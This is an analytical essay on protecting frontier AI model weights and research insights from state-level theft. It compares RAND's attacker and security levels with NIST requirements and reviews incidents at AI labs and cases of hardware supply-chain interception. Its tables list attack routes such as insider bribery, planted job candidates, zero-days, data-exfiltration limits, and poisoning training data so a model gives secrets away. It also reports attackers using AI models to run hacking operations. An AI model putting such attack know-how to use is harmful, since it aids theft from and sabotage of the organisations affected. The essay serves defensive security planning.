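A company can't credibly threaten to punish a foreign state. It depends on its government to identify the thief and respond, although it can help by keeping good records of activity on its systems. Someone also has to notice the theft before anyone can be punished for it. The 2013 task force was confident about attributing attacks on an existential scale, but a quietly copied file leaves investigators much less evidence.

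Deterrence by denial is more realistic. The 2017 task force thought that hardening the electric grid would force even Russia and China to work harder, and would probably make their attacks easier to attribute. An AI developer could similarly aim to keep out states with the capabilities of Iran or North Korea, and to make theft slow and risky for Russia and China. This goal falls short of full protection, but a company could use it to choose among NIST's requirements.

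A company can also adopt the idea of a protected core by putting its most valuable models on a few isolated machines that do nothing else. This works less well for a secret than for a weapon. Twenty working bombers can retaliate even if an attack has disabled the rest of the fleet, but a thief who copies the weights from one poorly protected server has them, however well the other copies are protected. The core therefore has to include every copy, which may be feasible for an unreleased model that only a small team uses but is much harder for a commercial model.

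### Limits of the scale

The scale dates from 2013, eight years before the first edition of SP 800-172, and capabilities have spread since. By 2017 the Defense Science Board thought that lesser powers could buy advanced tools or receive them from others. The scale's prices and short list of countries are therefore poor guides to which attackers have which capabilities now.

A single scale also combines qualities that don't always occur together, such as money, technical skill and access to suppliers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns people who might misuse openly released AI models, instead rates each actor on six attributes with a total of 29 tiers. Separate ratings describe an unusual attacker better, but they don't allow a simple statement such as "we can withstand Tier IV".

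The more serious problem for an AI developer is that the board graded actors rather than operations. The 2013 task force acknowledged that one might argue that Tier VI methods could penetrate almost any target, given enough time. Tier VI actors stand out because they have the money, people and equipment to run many such operations at once. A state that can recruit one engineer but not fifty falls just short of Tier VI, but the company that employs that engineer faces the same threat either way. Conversely, a Tier VI state may give a company low priority and send it only phishing emails. To decide how much protection it needs, a company has to estimate how much effort a state would devote to the company's model, which is why RAND's later scale for AI developers grades operations.

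## RAND's five levels of attacker and of protection for AI developers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, grades attacks from OC1 to OC5 ("operational capacity") and defenses from SL1 to SL5 ("security level"). A company at SL3 should probably be able to stop an attack at OC3, and the other levels match up in the same way. Several AI developers had already promised to match their security to the dangers of their models, but RAND found that they had not yet worked out the concrete measures. RAND wanted to give developers and the government a common way to discuss which defenses stop which attackers.

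### The five grades of operation

RAND's titles for the five grades are only examples of who might fall into each. The definitions are in terms of people, time, money and whatever the attackers already have:

| Level and title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
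| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has much less money and skill but can already reach sensitive systems |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
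| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |

These figures are ceilings, so an operation with 200 people and $30 million counts as OC5. At the ceilings, OC5 has ten times the staff of OC4 and a hundred times the money, or $1 million per person compared with $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4. Some of the difference pays for a longer operation. At these ceilings, a four-year OC5 operation uses 40 times the labor of an OC4 operation and spends $250,000 per person per year.

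The budgets also exclude what a state has already built. RAND points out that a state can reuse its tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs it far less than building them from scratch. The Defense Science Board's figure of billions of dollars for its top tiers was the cost of building the capability.

RAND grades individual operations, so one country can appear at several levels. It estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that even a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

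### How RAND estimated what each attacker can do

RAND listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to sending in soldiers. It drew them from published work and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in national security agencies. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, or if most of the experts who commented on the attack thought it new but likely. It also included a few because several experts said that they happen but that the evidence isn't public. Outsiders can't check those few, which are mainly attacks by the strongest states.

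The experts then estimated how likely each attack was to succeed at each level of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The final scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

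For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 defenses, plus the specific defense the attack is meant to defeat. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the thief toward the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a high score does not mean the attacker would probably steal them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk.

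Each score covers a single operation, and a state can try again. An attack with a 30% chance of success scores only 2, but a state that made five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

The table below gives RAND's estimates for four capabilities that matter in a comparison with SP 800-172. Attackers at OC1 and OC2 score no higher than 2 on any of them.

| Capability | Attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
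|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromise services or equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Compromise outside code that the company builds into its own | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Go through a vendor that has access to the company's information | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Zero-days | Find and exploit individual flaws | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Have direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Insiders | Bribe or persuade an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
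| | Extort an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Place a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical access | Reach sensitive machines directly | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Leave a malicious device where staff will plug it in | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Defeat digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Break in with armed agents | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The experts thought that a well-organized criminal gang would probably manage to exploit a zero-day or compromise a supplier's product. A company that prepares for these attacks is therefore not necessarily preparing for attacks by a state.

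How many zero-days an attacker has matters more than whether it has any. RAND argues that monitoring software and a modest number of backup defenses may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but that an attacker with 50 can break through each defense in turn.

OC5 attackers score two points higher than OC4 attackers on only six of the 38 attacks: reaching networks with no outside connection, defeating physical access controls, carrying out armed break-ins, planting a job candidate, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, and getting the company's own leaders to approve access. None of these is ordinary hacking over the internet, where OC4 attackers already score close to the maximum on many attacks. When a state makes an AI developer a top priority, the company should mainly expect more of the attacks that a conventional cybersecurity team has the least experience stopping.

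### The five security levels

RAND first assigned the defenses against each attack to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Planted candidates, for example, score 1 up to OC3 and 3 at OC4, so by this rule the defenses against them start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defenses. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

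SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good security practice, such as multifactor login, encryption and timely software updates. SL2 adds a penetration test by an outside firm and qualified security staff on call at all hours. It is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

From SL3 upward, the measures become more demanding and more specific to weights:

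| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from the outside world, with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that can run the model but not output its weights |
| Access | Staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; two people approve changes to sensitive code | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval | Nobody works with the system alone; armed guards at all times |
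| Personnel | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for those with access | A program like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel for those with direct access | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior and sensitive staff |
| Suppliers | Reviewed for security and reputation | Code audits for all hardware | Internal development, or sources that the national security community trusts |
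| Security team | At least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state-level attackers | A dedicated team of top specialists also hunts for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defense | Two | Four | Eight |

The layers are independent if each should hold even when all the others fail. RAND doubles the number of layers at each level because stronger attackers can exploit more unknown flaws.

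Several measures rely on the weights being too large to send out quickly. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model, and RAND suggests assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. If it were ten times smaller, the theft would still take more than 28 years.

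The limit on outgoing data works only if the thief can't switch it off and has no other copy of the weights to steal. SL4 therefore builds limits into the hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables, and applies them to every network connection. RAND suggests that the data sent out in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights.

The corresponding limit for SL5 is surprisingly high, at 50 gigabytes a month leaving the isolated network. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be taken out in 20 months. At this level, RAND relies mostly on having several people review and approve everything that leaves.

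RAND is also less confident about the top level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers matched to its level, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attackers at that level. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The hardest part of reaching SL5 is protecting a model that customers are using.

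RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* addresses this problem by proposing purpose-built facilities with separate zones, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Members of the original team also proposed a national "sprint" toward SL5 in an essay for IFP, a think tank. A separate SL5 standard followed in 2026.

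### Where the two NIST tiers fall

RAND cites SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 in its benchmark for SL3. It doesn't name SP 800-172 in any of the benchmarks. At SL4 it cites FedRAMP High, a demanding set of security requirements for the government's cloud suppliers, and at SL5 it asks for protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented information.

RAND wrote before the Pentagon finalized CMMC Level 3, and it expected the finished requirements to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors". It knew that the Pentagon intended Level 3 to protect information from APTs, and elsewhere it gives states as its example of an APT. It evidently thought that requirements written to counter APTs would stop criminals more reliably than intelligence services.

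RAND cites both sets of requirements alongside dozens of other measures, so complying with either set doesn't mean a company has reached SL3. The more precise placements of the NIST tiers below are inferences from comparing the measures themselves, and RAND did not make them.

The baseline is closest to SL2. Both require restricted access, multifactor login, encryption, staff training and an incident response plan, but the baseline doesn't require SL2's outside penetration test.

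Two of CMMC Level 3's additions, penetration testing and round-the-clock security coverage, already appear at SL2. SL3 calls for continuous testing and an elite outside team that has employee credentials and access to the company's code. SL3 also includes close equivalents of four enhanced requirements that Level 3 omits: dual authorization, enhanced personnel screening, monitoring for anomalies, and decoys. Level 3 keeps other enhanced requirements that fit SL3, such as regular searches for intruders. Level 3 therefore belongs between SL2 and SL3, somewhat lower than RAND's citation suggests.

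A company that met all 35 enhanced requirements NIST published in 2021, and filled in their blanks with demanding values, would come close to SL3. It would still lack SL3's most distinctive measure, which prevents even authorized staff from reading the weights directly. NIST was writing about information such as engineering drawings, which people have to open to do their jobs.

Most of the measures that separate SL4 from SL3, including hardware limits on outgoing data and a much larger security team, have no counterpart among the 35 requirements in SP 800-172. An agency could write such measures into a contract, and Revision 3 gives it more physical and supplier requirements to choose from. But a company's claim to comply with SP 800-172 is not, by itself, a reason to think it could stop an OC4 operation, let alone an OC5 one.

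### Protecting ideas as well as files

The 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to algorithmic insights. It keeps OC1 to OC5 and defines five matching "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. These supplement the levels for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each, such as SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights.

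The new list has 44 attacks, most of them inherited from the earlier one. Six are new and specific to insights:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing secrets out of people in conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Ideas are harder to guard than large files, mainly because they are small. A limit on data transfer speed that would hold back a terabyte for centuries would not stop a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

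Ideas are also spread across many places. A company can keep weights off employees' laptops, but a training method may appear in code, design documents, slides and chat messages, and in the memories of everyone who worked on it.

These leaks could be very valuable to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival with its own chips and researchers would benefit about as much from catching up on a year of this progress as from tripling its computing power.

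A company can't lock every copy of an idea in one place, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting how much any one person knows. At ISL2, the company informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff would also need clearances, face travel restrictions and possibly live on site.

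Such rules would greatly hinder research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Protecting weights interferes less with research, since many researchers can use a model without being able to copy it.

The NIST tiers suit written insights better than model weights, because a confidential design document is much like the documents contractors already protect. The tiers do less to protect an insight once an employee has read the document.

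### How firm the estimates are

Both RAND scales depend mainly on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. In the 2024 study, they largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 could do, which measures belonged in SL1 and SL2, and most kinds of ordinary hacking. Their views varied widely on supply chains, physical access, human intelligence and access to zero-days at scale. These capabilities most distinguish a leading state, so the scores for OC4 and OC5 deserve less confidence than the rest of the table.

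Experts disagreed just as widely about defenses. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limits on outgoing data work at all. If they don't, the 28-year calculation means very little.

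The 2026 study is based on a smaller group of 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in May 2025 and ten who took part separately. They gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. Experts from conventional cybersecurity tended to question expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic emissions, while most of those from the intelligence community considered these measures essential against states.

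The intelligence specialists have probably seen more of the relevant attacks, so their view of what states can do deserves more weight, but it doesn't settle whether a company should pay for the defenses. The two sides were closer on that question than they might seem, since supporters of strong security generally accepted that it would be costly.

Given this uncertainty, RAND sensibly says that its benchmarks are not a standard, expects to correct them, and tells companies to adapt them to their own circumstances. This is a good reason not to treat "SL4" as a certificate, especially since nobody has publicly tested a company against a full OC4 or OC5 operation. But the scale is more useful to an AI developer than NIST's definition of the APT, because experts can dispute a claim as specific as 100 people and $10 million.

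RAND's numbers may also become outdated. RAND estimated what attackers could do in 2024 and measured their strength largely by how many skilled people they had. The IFP essay warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, a small team could do work that RAND assigned to a much larger one.

RAND thinks it may have underestimated the threat, partly because there are probably attacks its experts had never heard of. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A lack of publicly known OC5 attacks on AI developers would therefore be only weak evidence that none has happened.

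## State operations against AI developers, and what the developers say they can withstand

The best-documented attempt by a state-linked group against an AI developer is a set of phishing emails. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to its staff (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). OpenAI described this as an attempt and didn't report a theft. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the group was also phishing governments around the world, and it used OpenAI's models to research vulnerabilities, write code and support the phishing. OpenAI banned the accounts, which it attributed to the group partly on information from a source it called credible but didn't name.

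The 2026 cases involve insiders or people trying to become insiders, and their connection to a state is less certain. Around 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices, hidden in an executive meeting room according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Prosecutors charged an engineer from Saudi Arabia with intercepting conversations. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that the complaint does not allege spying, and that prosecutors think he may have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that he was out on bond by late November and that his lawyer planned to defend the case.

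Anthropic wrote in a filing before its November share listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It didn't attribute the applicants to any state in that sentence. In the same filing, it warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

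None of these is a confirmed theft by a state. Even in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and secretly worked for two companies in China, which is not the same as working for Chinese intelligence services.

### Breaches with no known state role

Other attackers have got further than SweetSpecter. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, lists several cases. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. According to the essay, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched a program to release it to a limited set of users.

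Anthropic also exposed information that a spy who was watching could have collected without breaking in. In March 2026, it misconfigured the system that manages its web content, which revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early. Later that month, it accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

### Copying a model through its public interface

In a distillation attack, a company sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

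Distillation may be the most commercially damaging item in the record, but it is weak evidence of how well a developer guards its weights, because the copier never gets them. The copier uses an interface that the developer opened to customers. The defense is to recognize and block suspicious accounts, which neither NIST tier addresses.

States also misuse models against third parties. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign that used Claude, and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms extracted Claude's abilities. Only the alleged extraction targeted Anthropic's own property, and neither case involved breaking into Anthropic.

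### How strong these attackers had to be

The attackers' budgets and staffing aren't public, so the table grades each incident by the least capable attacker who could have done what became visible. Both the grades and the judgments about which NIST requirements would have helped are inferences.

| Incident | Publicly attributed to | Reported loss | Least capable attacker | Relevant NIST requirements |
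|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, disclosed 2024 | A suspected China-based group | None | OC2 for the emails, OC3 for a campaign that also covered several governments | Baseline training and malware protection; the enhanced tier adds training on APTs |
| OpenAI messaging system, 2023 | A hacker | Private information about its technology | OC2 | Probably baseline login and monitoring rules, though the method isn't public |
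| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An unauthorized group of users | Use of the model, not its weights | OC1 or OC2 | Baseline limits on access; Revision 3 adds supplier requirements |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | An employee, according to prosecutors | Not public | OC3, which includes lone insiders | Enhanced screening might help a little |
| False applicants to Anthropic, disclosed 2026 | Not stated | None stated | OC2 to apply, OC4 for a good chance of placing a trained agent | Baseline screening; enhanced screening, which CMMC Level 3 omits |
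| Distillation, disclosed 2026 | Six China-based firms | Imitations of the models' abilities | The scale fits poorly, because nobody broke in | None |

Nothing in the table required OC5, or even clearly required OC4. But these grades are minimums, because strong states often choose simple methods. For example, a state that directed an employee to plant a recorder would have had far more resources than the employee did.

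Grading attackers by method is also becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that an operation's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because AI has improved every stage of hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company was seeing the same method in every class of attacker it investigated.

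### Why the best operations are missing

A case becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then publishes or prosecutes it. OpenAI had outside help in attributing the SweetSpecter accounts, and the recorder was a physical object that a person could find.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, concluded in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that most state attacks are never detected. Ladish compared target lists in leaked NSA records with what had become public, and said that most of the targets never appeared there. The comparison doesn't quite establish the conclusion, since some victims may have discovered the intrusion and kept quiet, and a service doesn't necessarily succeed against everyone on its list. It also covers only one service, though it's hard to see why the best Chinese or Russian teams would be much easier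 to catch.

Governments may also know of operations they don't disclose. Al-Monitor reported that in the recorder case, the US Director of National Intelligence implied that national security was at stake, although the complaint alleged no espionage, and that prosecutors told the court more serious charges might follow. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have evidence of a state's involvement or only suspect it.

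Older thefts give a better idea of what determined states can do. Ladish's examples include the F-35 fighter. China stole its designs largely by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others, even though the US government had strong reason to protect the aircraft. AI developers also depend on a long chain of suppliers, and the group that reached Mythos Preview did so through a contractor's access.

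### Which attackers the developers plan for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies tying their safeguards to how dangerous their models become. These policies, and the reports that now accompany some of them, are the closest these companies come to saying publicly which attackers they expect to stop.

Anthropic has been the most explicit developer about which attackers it can withstand. Under its 2025 policy, it adopted a security standard meant to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examines this claim alongside those of other developers. Most attackers are criminals and amateurs, so the claim could be true even if Anthropic were not protected against top-tier state operations.

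In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic said that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve. It was still training stronger models, and the same risk report revealed an unreleased one more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

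This change makes the standard stricter, but it doesn't mean the defenses got worse. Anthropic had adopted some measures that RAND places at SL4 or close to it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how much data can leave. Anthropic enforces the data limits in the network, but RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware.

OpenAI makes fewer commitments that an outsider could check. The version of its Preparedness Framework current in mid-2026 requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached or are expected to reach "Critical" capability, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". This is useful because a thief would probably prefer an unreleased model. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. The commitment also would not cover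 a dangerous internal model that nobody had tested, or one that fell just short of Critical.

The 2025 text of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security at roughly SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, rising to about SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. Even the highest recommendation therefore does not cover top-priority state operations. DeepMind stresses that these are recommendations, which leaves it free to do less.

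The companies' spending suggests that they worry about more kinds of attackers than their policies cover. According to Constantin's summary of Financial Times reporting, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These are sensible responses to the insiders Anthropic says are out of scope, but a company can work on a threat for years before it can honestly claim to withstand it.

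### Outside estimates of where they stand

Several people have tried to place the developers on RAND's scale, and their answers have changed surprisingly little. Ladish gave an "informed guess" in February 2024. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gave a personal estimate based on work with the companies. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants US developers to have the option of SL5. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic.

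| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | An outsider's guess, two years after leaving Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4, and some much lower | Informal contact with companies |
| Mid-2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Roughly SL3 | The essay's own judgment, with public documents cited for particular measures |
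| December 2026 | Reviews reported by the Financial Times | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Two people familiar with the matter |

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the December reviews slightly more harshly, putting both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

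The four similar answers are less convincing than they look, because none comes from a published test of a company's defenses, and the people who make these estimates read the same RAND report and talk to many of the same security staff. Anthropic objected that RAND made the December assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair complaint about a rating as precise as "just below level 3". Brundage (2026), in a paper on auditing AI developers, argues more broadly that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading companies' security claims are accurate.

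The complaint matters less for state attacks. Anthropic's August report, written by people who do have access, excludes the same attackers that the reviewers thought Anthropic could not stop. Either an SL2 or an SL3 rating would imply that a company should expect to lose to a determined OC4 operation. It is harder to say whether OpenAI is in quite the same position, because it has published less.

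### Would the enhanced requirements help?

The incidents are a good argument for ordinary security. The people who gained access to Mythos Preview didn't need a zero-day. Ladish makes a similar point about Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some apparently teenagers, who breached Microsoft and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, in 2022. At Nvidia, they got in by tricking people, moved through the network, and stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. While methods like these still work, a developer would gain most from doing basic security well and then adding enhanced requirements such as isolation, dual authorization and tighter control of suppliers.

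But the incidents are a biased sample, because companies catch the simple attacks. They show that weak methods can succeed, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often strong methods do.

States will also put more effort into attacking AI developers as models improve. Ladish thinks that advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose which ones to attack, because a zero-day costs millions of dollars to develop and may become useless once someone detects it. A company that is number 400 on China's list of targets might be safe at SL4. Ladish expects the leading AI companies to be near the top, and so does Thiergart, who argues that models able to replace skilled workers would be among the most valuable resources on earth.

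Thiergart adds a motive for sabotage that would remain even if China caught up. Once AI systems do most AI research, a country delayed by weeks might lose its lead permanently, so each side would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other's training data or models. The saboteur might prefer damage too gradual to notice. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to take anything out. The enhanced requirements for checking software integrity and recovering from damage are more relevant to sabotage than to theft, although NIST did not design them for a model that has learned something subtly wrong.

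People who accept all of this still disagree about what a single company should do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for companies to defend against at least OC4 when an internal model, such as a version without safety training, poses more risk than anything they have released. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 was appropriate for the models that existed when it was written, mainly to stop criminals from stealing weights and publishing them. Real assurance would take SL5, but a careful company might fall behind less careful ones if it were the only one to pay for it. Ladish guessed that SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the figure was not well calibrated. If the cost is even half that, competition is a serious obstacle, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, is probably right that governments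 should require the companies to do more.

Cost is a much weaker excuse for the gaps that the public incidents exposed, because controlling a contractor's access or checking what a web system publishes costs a tiny fraction of what reaching SL5 would.

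## Hardware intercepted or altered before delivery

AI developers run their models on servers that other companies design, build and ship, and a state that alters a server before delivery may not need to break in afterwards. The Defense Science Board put states that do this in Tier V. None of the publicly known incidents at AI developers involved altered hardware. SP 800-172 has had supply-chain requirements since 2021, and NIST added more in Revision 3. These requirements help against counterfeits and careless suppliers, but a state that alters a genuine product can get around most of them.

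### Four cases

The best-documented interceptions are American. NSA documents that Edward Snowden took and journalists published in 2014 describe how the agency diverted network equipment on its way to foreign customers. Staff opened the boxes, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Photographs show them opening a Cisco carton. The NSA had to know which shipment was going to which customer and have a way to remove it from transit temporarily. It did not need the manufacturer's help, and Cisco had little chance to notice because the equipment was fine when it left. The buyer might have noticed a late delivery, a disturbed seal or changed firmware (the software built into a device). The evidence is strong because it is the agency's own account, but it doesn't show how often buyers found the implants.

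On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously across Lebanon. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged the operation. According to press accounts, which rely heavily on unnamed officials, Israeli intelligence used front companies to make the pagers and sell them under a Taiwanese brand, with explosives hidden in the batteries. If so, the attacker was the supplier and did not need to intercept a shipment. The operation required a believable company, a license to use the brand and a customer willing to place a large order. Hezbollah had the pagers for months and could have taken some apart, but explosives sealed inside a battery are hard to find. The pagers were clearly altered, though the details of how are less certain. The alteration became public only because the pagers exploded, and an attacker using an implant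 to steal data would have every reason to keep it secret.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch buyers who were diverting restricted chips to China. Some trackers were reportedly inside the servers themselves. The authorities needed only brief access to selected shipments, probably with help from someone in the supply chain. The resellers who unpacked the servers were best placed to notice the trackers, and some reportedly searched for them. The evidence is moderate because the report relied on unnamed sources. Of the four cases, this is the closest to an AI developer's situation because it involves the same kind of equipment, but a tracker is much simpler than an implant that can read a server's memory.

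The most famous case has the weakest evidence. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had got factories to add tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and others. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon firmly denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cybersecurity agency said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Such an operation would need people inside the factory or power over its managers, and anybody who compared a board with its design could have found the extra chip. Because an added chip stays on the board, the lack of a public example counts against the story more than it would for a hack that left no trace. The attack is technically plausible, but the report doesn't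 prove that it happened.

In the three better-supported cases, the attacker altered equipment meant for particular customers. A developer therefore has to check the machines it received and can't rely on tests someone else ran on the same model of server.

### What the 2021 requirements would catch

Under requirement 3.11.6e, a contractor must assess, respond to and monitor supply-chain risks. Under 3.11.7e, it must also write a plan for managing them and update it as often as the agency specifies. SP 800-172 lists counterfeits, tampering, improper delivery and malicious hardware among the risks. CMMC Level 3 includes both requirements.

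A thoughtful plan could make interception harder by having the company collect servers from the factory itself or order them through an intermediary so that an attacker doesn't know which shipment to take. But neither requirement makes anyone examine a delivered server. A contractor could comply by writing that it buys only from authorized distributors and reviewing that statement every year. That policy keeps out most counterfeits, but it would not have protected a customer whose genuine Cisco equipment the NSA had diverted.

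Requirement 3.14.1e, also part of Level 3, is more concrete and requires the contractor to verify the integrity of critical software using digital signatures or a "root of trust", a component that the system relies on to check everything else. When a server with a hardware root of trust starts up, a chip checks the maker's signature on the firmware and blocks altered versions from running. This should stop an attacker who replaces the firmware in transit but doesn't have the maker's signing key.

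The signature check does much less against an attacker who adds a component and leaves the firmware alone. A server with a tracker taped inside would still pass. The check also fails if a state has obtained the signing key or altered the chip that performs the check. Ross and colleagues note that security specialists consider hardware roots of trust more secure than other kinds. That is reasonable, but the buyer receives the trusted chip through the same supply chain as everything else. The agency also decides which software counts as critical, and it could easily leave out a network card's firmware.

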